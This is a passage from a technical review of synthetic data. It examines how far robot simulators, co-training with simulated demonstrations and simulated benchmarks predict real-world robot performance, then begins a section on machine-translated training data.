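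The value of synthetic plumes also depends on the real labels a developer already has. MethaneAIR, an instrument much like MethaneSAT, supplied over a thousand real plumes, so 185 simulated ones could add little. Sentinel-2 is much less like PRISMA, with far fewer and broader bands, and moving Sentinel-2 plume shapes into PRISMA scenes worked better than adapting a network trained on Sentinel-2 images. But MAPL-EMIT had nearly 20,000 times as many simulated plumes as the MethaneSAT study, which could explain part of the difference between their results.

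## Does simulation prepare robots for real conditions absent from their data?

Unlike a methane detector, a robot changes the scene in front of its camera, so a robot simulator has to accurately reproduce the effects of the robot's actions as well as how things look.

A robot policy is a program, now usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. Several times a second, it receives camera images and the robot's joint positions and outputs the next movements of the arm and gripper. Most policies discussed here learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task a few dozen times, and the network learns to reproduce the person's action at each moment. Others learn by reinforcement learning, trial and error with a reward for success. This takes so many attempts that developers mostly do it in simulation.

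If a robot's policy has a 1% chance of making an unrecoverable mistake at each of 100 steps, it will finish the task only 37% of the time. A slightly wrong movement can also leave the robot in a position that no demonstration covered, where its next movement is likely to be worse. A policy trained on few demonstrations therefore has coverage gaps even in the room where it was trained, for example when a cup is ten centimetres to the left of where it was in the demonstrations.

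Simulated demonstrations could easily cover such cases, but they differ from reality in two ways. The visual gap is the difference between the simulator's image of a scene and the real camera's, including differences in textures, shadows and lens distortion. The physical gap is the difference between what an action does in the simulator and what it does on the real robot. Contact and friction are hard to compute because whether a cup slips, for example, depends on fine details of two surfaces. Delays in the real robot can also add to the physical gap. If an object moves along a belt at 20 centimetres a second and the real hand closes a twentieth of a second later than the simulated one, the object will have moved an extra centimetre.

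A visual gap between simulation and reality can make a policy misjudge the scene, while a physical gap can lead it to choose a movement that works only in the simulator, even when it judges the scene perfectly.

### Domain randomisation

To use domain randomisation, a developer first lists the simulator settings that might differ from reality, such as camera position, table height, lighting and friction, and picks a range for each. Before every simulated attempt, a program draws a random value for each setting. It then runs the task and records the result, and the policy trains on recordings from all these slightly different worlds. If ξ stands for the settings and p(ξ) for the distribution they come from, the policy's observations x follow the distribution

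p_train(x) = ∫ p(x | ξ) p(ξ) dξ

*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the simulated distribution has to contain the real one but doesn't have to match it.

The method can work because a policy can't rely on anything that changes at random between attempts. If the table is at a different height each time, always reaching down by the same distance fails, so the policy has to estimate the height from the image. A policy with a memory of the last second or so can also estimate how slippery or heavy something is from the robot's movements.

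Randomisation can fail because reality lies outside the chosen ranges. If each of five ranges independently has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the chance that all five do is only 59%. Randomisation also can't add physics that the simulator lacks, such as motor delay. Very wide ranges create another problem, because a policy that must cope with any amount of friction is harder to train and may become slow and cautious.

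Jin and colleagues trace the method of randomising a simulator's settings to Tobin and colleagues, who in 2017 varied textures, lighting and camera settings. Their network trained only on unrealistic renders, but it located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres, and a robot using it picked the right object out of clutter in 38 of 40 attempts. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube, using a program that widened the ranges of the simulator's settings as the policy improved. In ten real trials with a hard scramble, the best policy completed at least half of the turns in six trials, and all of them in two of those six. In 2021, Kumar and colleagues trained a four-legged robot entirely in simulation. The simulated terrain had no steps, vegetation or sinking ground, but the robot crossed real sand, mud and tall grass without a failure and got down steps on a hiking trail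 in 70% of trials.

Jin and colleagues measured the effect of each randomised setting in more than 10,000 real trials. They used a vision-language-action model, a policy that follows written instructions and is built on a network pretrained on images and text. It learned five two-armed tabletop tasks from simulation alone, with 100 demonstrations per task. The real tests varied the tablecloth, lighting, objects, clutter and positions. Every version of the policy was trained on the same number of demonstrations, so the version without randomisation is a good matched control.

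| Randomised in training | Real success, averaged over five tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2% |
| Irrelevant objects on the table | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 12.9% |
| Background | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 20.8% |
| Table height | 26.6% |
| All five | 37.8% |

Most of the published percentages are consistent with 260 trials per task and version. That would make the standard error of each at most about 3 points, so the large differences in the table are very unlikely to be due to chance in the trials. Geometry mattered more than appearance, perhaps because a real camera and table are never exactly where the simulator puts them. Changing the camera position or background at every step of an attempt, instead of once per attempt, helped further.

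The gain varied widely between tasks. In real tests, success at clicking a bell rose from 2.7% to 49.7%, but success at hitting a block with a hammer rose only from 0% to 11.5%. In simulation, success at the hammer task rose from 17% to 49%. Reinforcement learning in randomised simulations raised average success across the five tasks to 42.8%, the highest for any policy trained without real demonstrations.

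### Co-training

Developers usually have at least a few real demonstrations, and co-training uses them together with simulated ones. The policy minimises

L = α L_sim + (1 − α) L_real

where L_sim and L_real are its average errors in reproducing the simulated and the real actions, and α is the mixing ratio. In practice, the training program draws each example from the simulated set with probability α.

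Because both terms are averages, α sets the influence of each dataset regardless of its size. Suppose there are 1,000 simulated demonstrations and 20 real ones, all equally long. Pooling them weights every demonstration equally, which corresponds to an α of about 0.98. At α = 0.5, each real demonstration counts 50 times as much as a simulated one, and the policy may memorise the 20 real ones. At α = 0.999, each real one counts a twentieth as much, so the policy learns little about how reality differs from the simulation.

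These dataset sizes come from an experiment in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), in which a humanoid robot moved a cup from a plate to a table. Success in real trials peaked at 95% with α = 0.99. An even split did worse, and values above 0.99 lowered success to as little as 60%, below the 65% of a policy trained only on the real demonstrations. Developers can't work out the best value from the error bound for mixed training data, so they have to try several on the real robot, and the highest score may be partly due to luck.

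Maddukuri and colleagues tested co-training on six tasks, with 50 real demonstrations per task for a robot arm and 20 for a humanoid. The simulated data came from "digital cousins", simulations that match the real setup's task and types of object but don't copy it exactly, and from existing simulations made for other purposes. Adding both kinds to the real data raised average success on the real robots from 45.3% to 83.2%. Closing a cabinet door, where success rose from 10% to 100%, accounted for 40% of that gain. Without that task, the average rose from 52.4% to 79.8%.

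The percentages suggest that most tasks had between 20 and 36 trials, so the average is much more reliable than any single task's result. The existing simulations alone raised the average to roughly three-quarters. When the arm moved objects from a counter to a sink, success fell from 67% to 53% with 500 simulated demonstrations instead of 10,000, and from 67% to 56% when the simulated camera's position didn't roughly match the real one's.

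*Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining Of Diffusion Policies For Planar Pushing* (Wei, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) studied a single task, pushing an object across a table, in much more depth. The team trained over 40 policies for the real robot and ran more than 800 real trials. Simulated data helped most when real data was scarce. Adding more simulated data improved performance up to a plateau, and adding real data raised the plateau.

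### Telling simulation from reality

Wei and colleagues also found that some visual difference between simulation and reality improved the co-trained policy. They trained small classifiers on the policies' internal representations (the numbers a network computes from an image) and found that the best policies had learned to distinguish simulated scenes from real ones.

Being able to tell simulation from reality can help a robot policy because the right movement can depend on which one it is in. If the simulated table is more slippery than the real one, the same push needs less force in the simulator, and a policy that can't tell the two apart has to guess how much to use. The bird classifier went wrong by using traces of the generator as a clue to the label, since a bird's species doesn't depend on how someone made the picture.

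Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, work this out for diffusion policies, which produce a movement by gradually removing noise from a random one. They show that an ideal co-trained policy mixes what it would learn from each dataset separately. The weight on the real data is

W_real = (1 − α) p_real / [(1 − α) p_real + α p_sim]

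where p_real and p_sim measure how closely the current observation and a candidate movement match the examples in each set. The match depends on the policy's internal representation of the images.

If real and simulated images have completely different representations, p_sim is close to zero whenever the robot is in the real world, so the policy ignores the simulated data. If the representations are identical, the policy can't choose between simulated and real movements where the two conflict, and a high α favours the simulated ones.

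Co-training works best between these extremes, when the representations are close but still distinguishable. If α is 0.9, real examples get 77% of the weight where they match 30 times as well as simulated ones, but only 1% where they match a tenth as well, so there the policy follows the simulated examples. Simulated data could therefore fill a coverage gap without overriding the real data elsewhere.

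The experiments by Lei and colleagues mostly fit this account. As they varied the mixing ratio, closer representations generally went with higher success, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8. But small classifiers could still distinguish the two sources almost perfectly. In another experiment, a second simulator stood in for reality. When the two simulators differed only in their physics, the correlation could turn negative. On two of the three tasks, success was higher when the simulators also looked different, perhaps because the visual difference helped the policy pick the right movement. When Lei and colleagues deliberately pushed the representations apart, average success fell only from 52% to 47%, so the evidence that closeness causes success is fairly weak.

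They also built a method on this idea. It labels each example as simulated or real, and trains the rest of the representation so that a classifier can't tell the difference. They report average success rates of 51% for ordinary co-training and 70% for the new method in real trials on three tasks. But these averages use only the best of three mixing ratios for each task, chosen using the same 30 trials used to calculate its score. Across all three ratios, ordinary co-training succeeded in 104 of 270 trials (39%) and the new method in 147 (54%). Training on real data alone succeeded in 25 of 90 (28%). The new method still does best, but the advantage of ordinary co-training over real data alone shrinks from 23 percentage points to 11.

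### Real trials under conditions seen only in simulation

Researchers can test whether simulation fills a coverage gap by leaving a condition out of the real demonstrations, including it in the simulated ones, and then running the policy in that condition on a real robot. These tests usually have few trials. If a policy succeeds in 10 of 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 30% to 70%. Reliably detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 70% would take about 90 trials per policy.

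Maddukuri and colleagues left out real demonstrations in which the object started in the middle of the work area, but kept simulated ones. Co-training raised real-world success there from 11% to 28% for the arm and from 43% to 100% for the humanoid. The gap was fairly mild because the real demonstrations covered the positions all around it. Co-training also helped with new objects, but most of the arm's new object types were missing from its digital cousin too.

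Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Domain Adaptation for Sim-and-Real Policy Co-Training*, tested larger changes. They collected 10 to 25 real demonstrations per task in one part of the work area and 1,000 simulated ones covering all of it. The real tests used starting positions, surface textures or object shapes that were missing from the real demonstrations. Some policies used ordinary camera images, and others used point clouds, which record the three-dimensional positions of surfaces without their colours.

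Cheng and colleagues also added a term to the co-training loss that gives simulated and real images similar representations when the robot is in a similar pose. The table shows average success in the new conditions.

| Training | Camera images, three tests | Point clouds, six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0% | 17% |
| Simulation only | 0% | 48% |
| Co-training | 10% | 50% |
| Co-training with matched representations | 40% | 67% |

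Simulation alone did almost as well as co-training when the robot used point clouds but failed completely when it used camera images, so the visual gap was evidently the main obstacle. The success rates for individual tests are all multiples of 10%, which suggests ten trials per test. If so, matching the representations raised successes from 3 to 12 of 30 with images, which is unlikely to be luck, and from 30 to 40 of 60 with point clouds, which could more easily be luck.

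Lei and colleagues tried a similar matching method and got 105 successes in 270 real trials, compared with 104 for ordinary co-training. They left out a step that Cheng and colleagues had found important, which selects similar pairs of simulated and real demonstrations. Cheng and colleagues also chose slow tasks in which differences between simulated and real physics mattered little, so their policies depended less on distinguishing simulation from reality.

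*Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (Fang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combined simulation with recordings of people doing the tasks by hand. The simulation supplied movements that a robot can make, and the recordings supplied realistic images. The policy trained on both, then on 80 real robot demonstrations per task. In new scenes it succeeded in 62.5% of 80 trials, compared with 8.8% for real robot data alone. But those scenes had wrinkled cloths, plush toys and flashing lights that were missing from the simulation as well.

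Only their test of object positions used a condition that appeared only in the simulated data. The real and human demonstrations of stacking two bowls covered a grid of nine positions, while the simulation covered a wider area. The researchers tested a grid of 16 positions, ten times each, and scored the share of the task's steps that the robot completed. Adding simulated data raised the score from 24% to 60% at the seven new positions and from 61% to 84% at the nine familiar ones. The improvement was larger at the new positions, but simulation clearly helped in ways other than covering them.

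Another test, in *HyperSim* (Dong, Luo and colleagues, 2026), required a robot to lift an object out of a deep bin while a person abruptly moved the object. One policy, trained on 35 real demonstrations and ordinary simulated ones, succeeded on the first attempt in 5 of 20 trials (25%). Another, trained on the same real demonstrations and simulated ones in which the object jumped just before the grasp, succeeded in 12 of 20 (60%). The first policy is close to a matched control, so this small test is more informative than its size suggests.

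*Getting Out and Getting Back* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest test, in which a robot hand had to pick objects off a moving belt and sort them by colour. All policies trained on the same 100 real demonstrations, and four also trained on about 1,500 simulated ones. The researchers made four versions of the simulated data. They either calibrated the simulator carefully to the real cameras and robot or set it up from rough measurements and standard values, and they either adapted the movements from human demonstrations or computed them with a motion planner. All four versions covered the same objects and belt speeds, with the same random variation in appearance.

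Each policy had 50 real trials. In 26 of them, the robot faced conditions that appeared in the simulated data but not in the real demonstrations: red light, a faster belt, new objects, or all three together.

| Training data | Successes, familiar conditions (24 trials) | Successes, conditions only in simulation (26 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 16 | 10 |
| Plus rough simulator, planned movements | 18 | 11 |
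| Plus rough simulator, human-like movements | 20 | 14 |
| Plus calibrated simulator, planned movements | 21 | 17 |
| Plus calibrated simulator, human-like movements | 23 | 20 |

Adding the best simulated data to the real data doubled the number of successes in conditions missing from the real data. The 95% intervals for the success rate, 22% to 57% with real data alone and 58% to 89% with the best mixture, just fail to overlap. Data from the rough simulator with planned movements covered the same conditions but added only one success. In this case, the simulation had to be accurate as well as cover the missing conditions.

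The results for individual conditions are much less certain. Half of the improvement came from red light, where the robot succeeded in 2 of 8 trials after training on real data alone and 7 of 8 after training on the best mixture. Liu and colleagues treat most of the differences between their simulated datasets as trends because the intervals overlap.

They also saw policies switch between styles of movement within a single attempt. One robot approached an object as the human demonstrators had and missed it. It then accelerated along the belt and caught the object with a fast, direct movement typical of the planned simulations. The real data contained few such recoveries because the researchers had discarded failed demonstrations. This fits the account by Lei and colleagues, in which policies rely on simulated examples where real ones are missing, but the evidence comes from selected attempts.

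The studies disagree about whether the visual or physical gap between simulation and reality matters more. Jin and colleagues found that realistic rendering helped more than realistic physics, while Liu and colleagues cite Wei and colleagues as finding the physical gap more harmful. The difference may come from the tasks, since friction affects how a pushed object slides, while a firmly gripped object mostly moves with the hand. Liu and colleagues calibrated vision and physics together, so their experiment can't separate the two effects.

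### Collecting real demonstrations instead

A developer could also spend the effort on more real demonstrations. Fang and colleagues compared training sets that took the same amount of human time to collect, and didn't count simulation time because it runs unattended. With eight hours of work on the bowl task, a mixture of robot, human and simulated data beat real robot data alone by 45 percentage points in new scenes, and beat real robot data plus simulation by 35. Adding only simulation to the real robot data therefore gained 10 points, or two more successes in 20 trials. Most of the advantage appeared only when the researchers also used human recordings.

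In Dong and colleagues' bin-picking task, a pretrained policy succeeded within three attempts in 45% of trials after 20 real demonstrations and in 70% after 35. Adding simulated data to the 20 demonstrations raised success to 65%. The simulated data therefore helped roughly as much as 15 more real demonstrations, although each figure comes from only 20 trials, so a single success changes it by 5 points.

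Liu and colleagues made a larger comparison using their company's own pretrained robot model. Trained on 1,000 real demonstrations, the model succeeded in 41 of 50 trials. Trained on 100 real demonstrations and the best simulated data, it succeeded in 45. In the 26 trials that tested conditions missing from the real data, it succeeded 17 and 21 times, respectively. These differences are small enough to be luck, but the simulated data did at least roughly replace 900 real demonstrations.

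Some of the benefit of simulated data may come from extra training on the task, whether or not the data covers the missing condition. In the same study, Liu and colleagues also trained π0.5, a pretrained model from another developer, on real data alone. Going from 100 to 1,000 real demonstrations raised its successes in the new conditions from 6 to 20 of 26, although the demonstrations showed none of those conditions. More training under ordinary conditions can evidently make a policy more robust in unfamiliar ones.

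Calibration also takes work that these comparisons leave out. Liu and colleagues had to calibrate the cameras, locate the robot and belt precisely, and fit 29 parameters of the arm's controller to recordings of its movements. They don't report how long this took or how many real demonstrations they could have collected in that time. Their pretrained model already succeeded in 40 of 50 trials when trained on planned movements from the rough simulator, compared with 41 when trained on 1,000 real demonstrations.

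## When can a simulated or generated test stand in for a real one?

Comparing two robot policies reliably can take about 90 real trials of each, and someone usually has to reset the scene after every trial. A simulator can run thousands of trials unattended. Whether simulated trials can replace real ones depends on what the developer wants to learn.

A simulated test can most easily stand in for a real one when the goal is to find failures. If a driving model misses pedestrians in generated snow, the developer can check a few real snow scenes, so a false alarm is easy to catch. Ranking models is harder because the simulator must not favour some models over others. Estimating real performance is hardest because the simulated score must be accurate, or the developer must know how far off it is.

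### Finding failures

Hofmeijer and colleagues describe synthetic tests as a probe. A developer can change one factor, such as the lighting, keep everything else fixed, and attribute any change in the score to that factor. Real recordings rarely allow this, because a snowy street usually differs from a clear one in many ways besides the snow.

But a simulator can exaggerate harmless changes and understate harmful ones. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, tested five vision-language-action policies on nine tabletop tasks. They ran 1,115 trials on a real robot arm and 11,800 in three simulators, changing the scene's appearance, its layout, the wording of the instruction or the objects to handle. For each policy, they rescaled the harm from each change so that the least damaging change scores 0 and the most damaging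 scores 1. The table shows averages over the policies.

| Test | Appearance | Wording | Layout | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| REALM simulator | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena simulator | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

REALM ranked the four changes in the same order as tests on the real robot. A developer who relied on VLA-Arena would have worked on layout, although new objects caused more failures on the real robot. The third simulator, SIMPLER, had no test with new objects.

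Simulation also seems better at identifying difficult conditions than difficult individual cases. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) built a simulated copy of an inexpensive robot arm and its real workspace. He trained and tested one policy in the simulator and another on the real arm. Both did best at putting a single object in a bin and got worse as the objects became less familiar. But when he matched 906 trials by task and objects, the policies had the same outcome only 66% of the time, compared with about 49% expected by chance. Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the policies' training and in the objects' positions.

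The scoring can be wrong too. In a simulator, a program usually decides whether the robot succeeded. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) examined these programs and found that they count some failed attempts as successes and some successful ones as failures. Correcting the programs changed the success rates of published policies.

### What a correlation measures

Researchers usually judge a simulator's rankings by the correlation between simulated and real scores. Pearson's correlation, r, is 1 if the pairs of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation. Spearman's correlation, ρ, compares only the rank orders. Suppose four policies have these success rates (the numbers are invented):

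| Policy | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 60% |
| B | 40% | 65% |
| C | 50% | 70% |
| D | 60% | 75% |

Both correlations are 1, and the simulator correctly ranks D as the best policy. But every simulated score is 15 to 30 points too high, and D's lead over A is only half as large as in reality.

A high correlation is also easier to get when the policies differ widely in performance. A simulator that separates very good policies from very bad ones can have a high correlation and still rank similar policies incorrectly, and developers often choose between similar ones.

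### Street scenes in generated weather

In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2024) tested 40 published models that label every pixel of a street scene, all trained only on Cityscapes, a collection of ordinary street photographs. They trained Stable Diffusion to turn Cityscapes label maps into street scenes, then added a word such as "snow" to the prompt to create test images. Each generated image follows an existing label map, so it needs no new labeling. They used no real photographs of the new conditions to build the test, so the generator's ability to depict snow came from its pretraining.

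They then compared the models' scores with the same models' scores on real photographs of each condition. The table shows Pearson correlations for the original generator, for a larger version of Stable Diffusion, and for the ordinary Cityscapes test, which a developer would have anyway.

| Real condition | Generated images | Larger generator | Ordinary Cityscapes test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian streets | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
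| Fog | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Rain | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Snow | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Night | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.39 |

For snow and night, the generated images predicted the real ranking far better than the ordinary test did. For fog and Indian streets, they did no better than the ordinary test until Loiseau and colleagues used the larger generator. A program that computes fog from optics reached 0.82, well above the 0.349 that Agnihotri and colleagues found for simulated fog, but the two results come from different sets of models.

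The generated test predicted the models' rankings better than their scores. Two of the models, DeepLab and SegFormer, score almost the same on ordinary photographs (80.8% and 80.9%, measured by the overlap between predicted and true regions). On real snow, SegFormer leads by 57.3% to 45.0%. On generated snow it also leads, but only by 43.9% to 40.7%, which understates both its score and its lead.

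Loiseau and colleagues also inserted unfamiliar objects into street scenes to test whether models notice them. With 656 images chosen by hand for realism, most correlations with a real test were about 0.8. With all 23,040 generated images, they ranged from 0.49 to 0.79. The hand-picked images had no clear advantage in training, so a test may need more realistic images than training does.

They suggest using generated images to discard weak prototypes before testing the rest on real data. That seems reasonable for models like these 40, none of which had trained on the generated images.

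### Robots in simulated copies of real scenes

Kadian and colleagues' navigation simulator predicted real results well only after they adjusted it using real runs. In 2024, Li, Hsu and colleagues introduced SIMPLER, which tests policies for robot arms by placing simulated objects in front of a photograph of the real background. SIMPLER ranked the policies of the time in much the same order as real trials did. But a flat photograph can't show how the scene changes as the camera moves, and many newer policies use a camera on the robot's wrist.

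In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the average rank correlation with real results was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM. VLA-Arena's correlation was 1 when the wording changed but 0 when the appearance changed. These figures are rough because they are based on only five policies, and with about 45 real trials per policy for each kind of change, some of the real rankings could easily be wrong.

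In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reconstructed whole scenes in three dimensions from a few minutes of video, so the simulator could render them from any angle. They tested four kinds of policy in six real scenes and their simulated copies, with 20 real and 50 simulated trials per policy in each scene. The correlation between real and simulated results averaged 0.9, and the lowest for any scene was 0.81. Before the test, they briefly trained every policy on simulated demonstrations from other scenes. Without that step, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately.

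Hickok ran five policies in his simulator and on the real arm, using the same 45 layouts. One of the policies combines a language model with Galaxea 0.5, a learned policy that does the grasping.

| Policy | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% |

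The simulated and real rankings agree exactly, which a random order would do once in 120 times. But the bottom three policies had only 11, 8 and 7 real successes, so another 45 trials could easily reorder them. The simulator overstated success by 9 to 31 points, partly because the real bin was lighter than the simulated one and easier to knock over. Galaxea 0.5 led GR00T by 11 points in simulation and 29 in reality.

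Policies can succeed more often on a real robot than in simulation, so Hickok's recommendation to treat simulated success as an upper bound doesn't hold for simulators in general. In *GSWorld* (2025), two policies averaged 41% and 43.5% success in reconstructed scenes but 50% and 55% on the real robot.

How to interpret a correlation also depends on what each pair of simulated and real scores represents. The *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), from the robotics company X Square Robot, reports a correlation of 0.84, but for a single policy. This shows that the simulator reflects how well that policy does on different tasks, not that it can rank policies. *MANIGUARD* (2026) reports 0.91 over twelve combinations of three policies with various tasks and conditions. Some of that agreement may arise because the same conditions are hard in both simulation and the real world. The paper concludes that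 simulation predicts which policy is safer but not how unsafe a policy is.

### Learned video simulators

A learned video simulator is a network that predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's actions. It needs no three-dimensional models or equations of motion, but it can predict physically impossible events. Jain and colleagues tested Ctrl-World, an openly available one, and found that objects often changed unrealistically when the robot touched them and that it ranked the policies wrongly.

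*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports much better results from a newer simulator. The paper compared six policies in 90 matched sessions each and found a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates, with a language model judging the videos. For each session, the simulator received the first image and the policy's whole sequence of actions. If those actions came from the real sessions, as seems likely, the policies never had to react to the generated images. The result would then show that the simulator can predict the outcome of given actions, but not that it could replace the real sessions.

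In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), the policies acted inside the simulator. Simulated and real scores correlated strongly on all four tasks, with the simulated scores slightly higher. But the starting positions came from the simulator's training distribution, so the result does not extend to conditions the simulator had not learned.

### High scores on LIBERO

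LIBERO is one of the most widely used simulated benchmarks for robot arms. According to *DeepInsight II* (2026), it has four groups of ten tasks, with 50 attempts at each task, or 2,000 trials per model. Many policies now score above 90%.

In 2025, two research teams published variants of the LIBERO benchmark, LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus, that make small changes to its scenes and instructions. LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 test cases covering seven kinds of change. According to Hickok's summary, policies that score above 90% on the original benchmark fall below 30% on the variants, or even to zero.

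Jiang, Tan and colleagues point out in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) that the changed scenes lie outside LIBERO's training distribution. The drop may therefore come from poor generalisation rather than overfitting to the benchmark. Either way, a high LIBERO score is not evidence that a policy can handle such changes.

Jiang and colleagues also showed that a policy can score well on LIBERO without understanding instructions. They trained a small network that receives a task number instead of the written instruction. It scored 99.0%, 100%, 98.8% and 92.4% on LIBERO's four task groups, where the best published results were 99.8%, 100%, 99.5% and 98.8%. This shortcut doesn't work on every benchmark. On RoboCasa, the same kind of network reached only 18.8%, compared with a best result of 79.2%.

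The objection about unfamiliar scenes does not apply to a third experiment. CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, always starts its test with the blocks in the same positions, although their positions vary during training. When Jiang and colleagues drew new test positions from the training range, one leading policy's average fell from 4.17 to 3.14 completed tasks out of five. Two older, lower-scoring policies lost less. This pattern would be expected if newer policies have gradually become fitted to the benchmark's fixed positions.

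The LIBERO variants and the CALVIN experiment are simulated, so they can't show how the benchmarks relate to reality. Jain and colleagues tested that by training their policies on LIBERO and comparing the scores with real trials. Nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95% on LIBERO, but their performance in the real trials ranged from poor to good. A benchmark can't rank policies when almost all of them score near the maximum.

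### Training in the test's own simulator

Suppose we add a fifth policy, E, to the invented example. Its developers trained it in the same simulator the test uses, and it succeeds in 85% of simulated trials but only 35% of real ones. E ranks first in simulation but second-worst in reality, and r falls from 1 to 0.24. The correlation fell even though the simulator is the same, because the original r described only policies that had not trained in it.

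Jiang and colleagues came close to building such a policy. On SimplerEnv, the public version of SIMPLER, policies normally train on recordings of real robots. X-VLA, a large policy trained on a broad mixture of real and simulated data, succeeds in 92 of 96 trials. Jiang and colleagues trained a very small policy for each task, using 120 demonstrations recorded in simulation under conditions close to the official test's. Across all tasks, these policies succeeded in 91 of 96 trials. The simulated demonstrations were their only robot training data, so the score is hardly evidence that they would work on a real robot.

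Two studies measured how the correlation changes with the amount of training in the simulator. Jain and colleagues mixed 10% simulated demonstrations into the policies' original training data. A few hundred training steps improved the correlation considerably, and 1,000 steps made it consistently high, but much longer training lowered it again. Wang and colleagues found that light training on REALM data raised REALM's average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875, but they warn that too much training makes policies fit particular movements, which hides how well they generalise.

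An unfamiliar simulator probably lowers some policies' scores more than others', so the gap between simulated and real scores varies for reasons that have little to do with real-world performance. A little training in the simulator removes much of that variation. With a lot of training, even weak policies learn the simulator's scenes, and the simulated scores no longer show real differences between policies.

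In both studies, every policy had the same amount of practice in the simulator. Hickok's four learned policies also had equal practice, at least in computing time, and their ranking held even though he had trained them on demonstrations from the simulator used for the test. A fair ranking may therefore depend more on treating all the policies alike than on keeping them out of the simulator. Equal treatment is impossible when a developer compares a model trained on synthetic data with one that was not.

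### Combining many simulated trials with a few real ones

A developer who needs an estimate of real performance can measure the simulator's error and subtract it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a statistical method called prediction-powered inference. The developer runs N simulated trials, plus n cases both in the simulator and in reality. If f is a simulated result and Y a real one, the estimate of real performance is

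(1/N) Σ f_j + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − f_i)

The first term is the simulated average, and the second is the average difference between the real and simulated results on the paired cases.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 72% of 5,000 simulated trials, and that in 100 cases run both in the simulator and in reality, it succeeds 70 times in the simulator and 60 times in reality. The correction is −10 points, so the estimated real success rate is 62%. The precision of this estimate depends on whether the simulated and real trials succeed in the same cases. The table compares two simulators that both give these totals.

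| | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Success in both | 60 | 42 |
| Success only in simulation | 10 | 28 |
| Success only in reality | 0 | 18 |
| Failure in both | 30 | 12 |
| Standard error of the estimate | 3.1 points | 6.7 points |

The 100 real trials alone would give an estimate of 60% with a standard error of 4.9 points. Adding simulator 1 reduces the standard error to 3.1 points, which would otherwise take about 250 real trials. In simulator 2, simulated success is unrelated to real success, so the correction mostly adds noise and makes the estimate worse than using the real trials alone.

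The method reduces uncertainty only if the paired differences vary less than the real results do. When simulated and real results are equally spread out, this requires a correlation above 0.5 across individual cases. More simulated trials don't reduce the noise in the correction, which is estimated from only 100 pairs, so even with unlimited trials in simulator 1, the standard error would stay at 3.0 points.

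Badithela and colleagues tried the method on real robots with 60 paired cases at a time. When the correlation over cases was 0.72, it saved over 25% of the real trials needed for an equally narrow interval. At 0.59 it saved over 20%, and at about zero it saved nothing. To steady the simulated results, they averaged 20 simulated trials for each real one, varying the starting positions slightly.

This correlation differs from the one that measures ranking, and a simulator can do well on one and badly on the other. Hickok's simulator ranked five policies perfectly, but of his 225 paired trials, 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 only in reality. The differences between paired results have a variance of about 0.25, compared with 0.23 for the real results alone, so the correction would have made an estimate of the policies' average success slightly less precise. Giving the simulated terms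 less weight in the formula would have produced a small gain in precision instead.

The estimate is also reliable only if the paired cases are a random sample of the conditions the developer cares about and the other simulated trials come from the same mixture. Badithela and colleagues had about 120 real objects but took over 2,000 more from public collections of three-dimensional models. They removed kinds of object that were missing from the real set, but if the remaining models were easier to grasp than real objects, the estimate would be too high. Similarly, a developer can't use pairs recorded in clear weather to correct a simulator's results in fog, because the simulator's error in fog may be quite different.

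## Does machine-translated data fill the gap for languages with little text?

For most languages, developers can't find enough text to train a good language model. Instructions, the example requests and answers that teach a model to act as an assistant, are even scarcer. Developers commonly use machine translation to turn English documents or instructions into training data. The model needs to handle what speakers of the language actually write and ask about, but developers often test it on translated English questions. The training data and the test may then share the same flaws, as they do when one generator produces both.

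Translated text tends to be simpler and more uniform than text written directly in a language, and it often keeps the phrasing of the original. Researchers call these traits translationese, and they appear in human translations too.

### Back-translation

The problem first showed up in tests of translation programs. To train an English-to-German program, developers need matching sentences in both languages, which are much scarcer than German text alone. In back-translation, they train a German-to-English program on the pairs they have, then run it on a large amount of German text and add the resulting pairs to the training set. The English in these new pairs is machine-made, but the German that the final program learns to produce is real.

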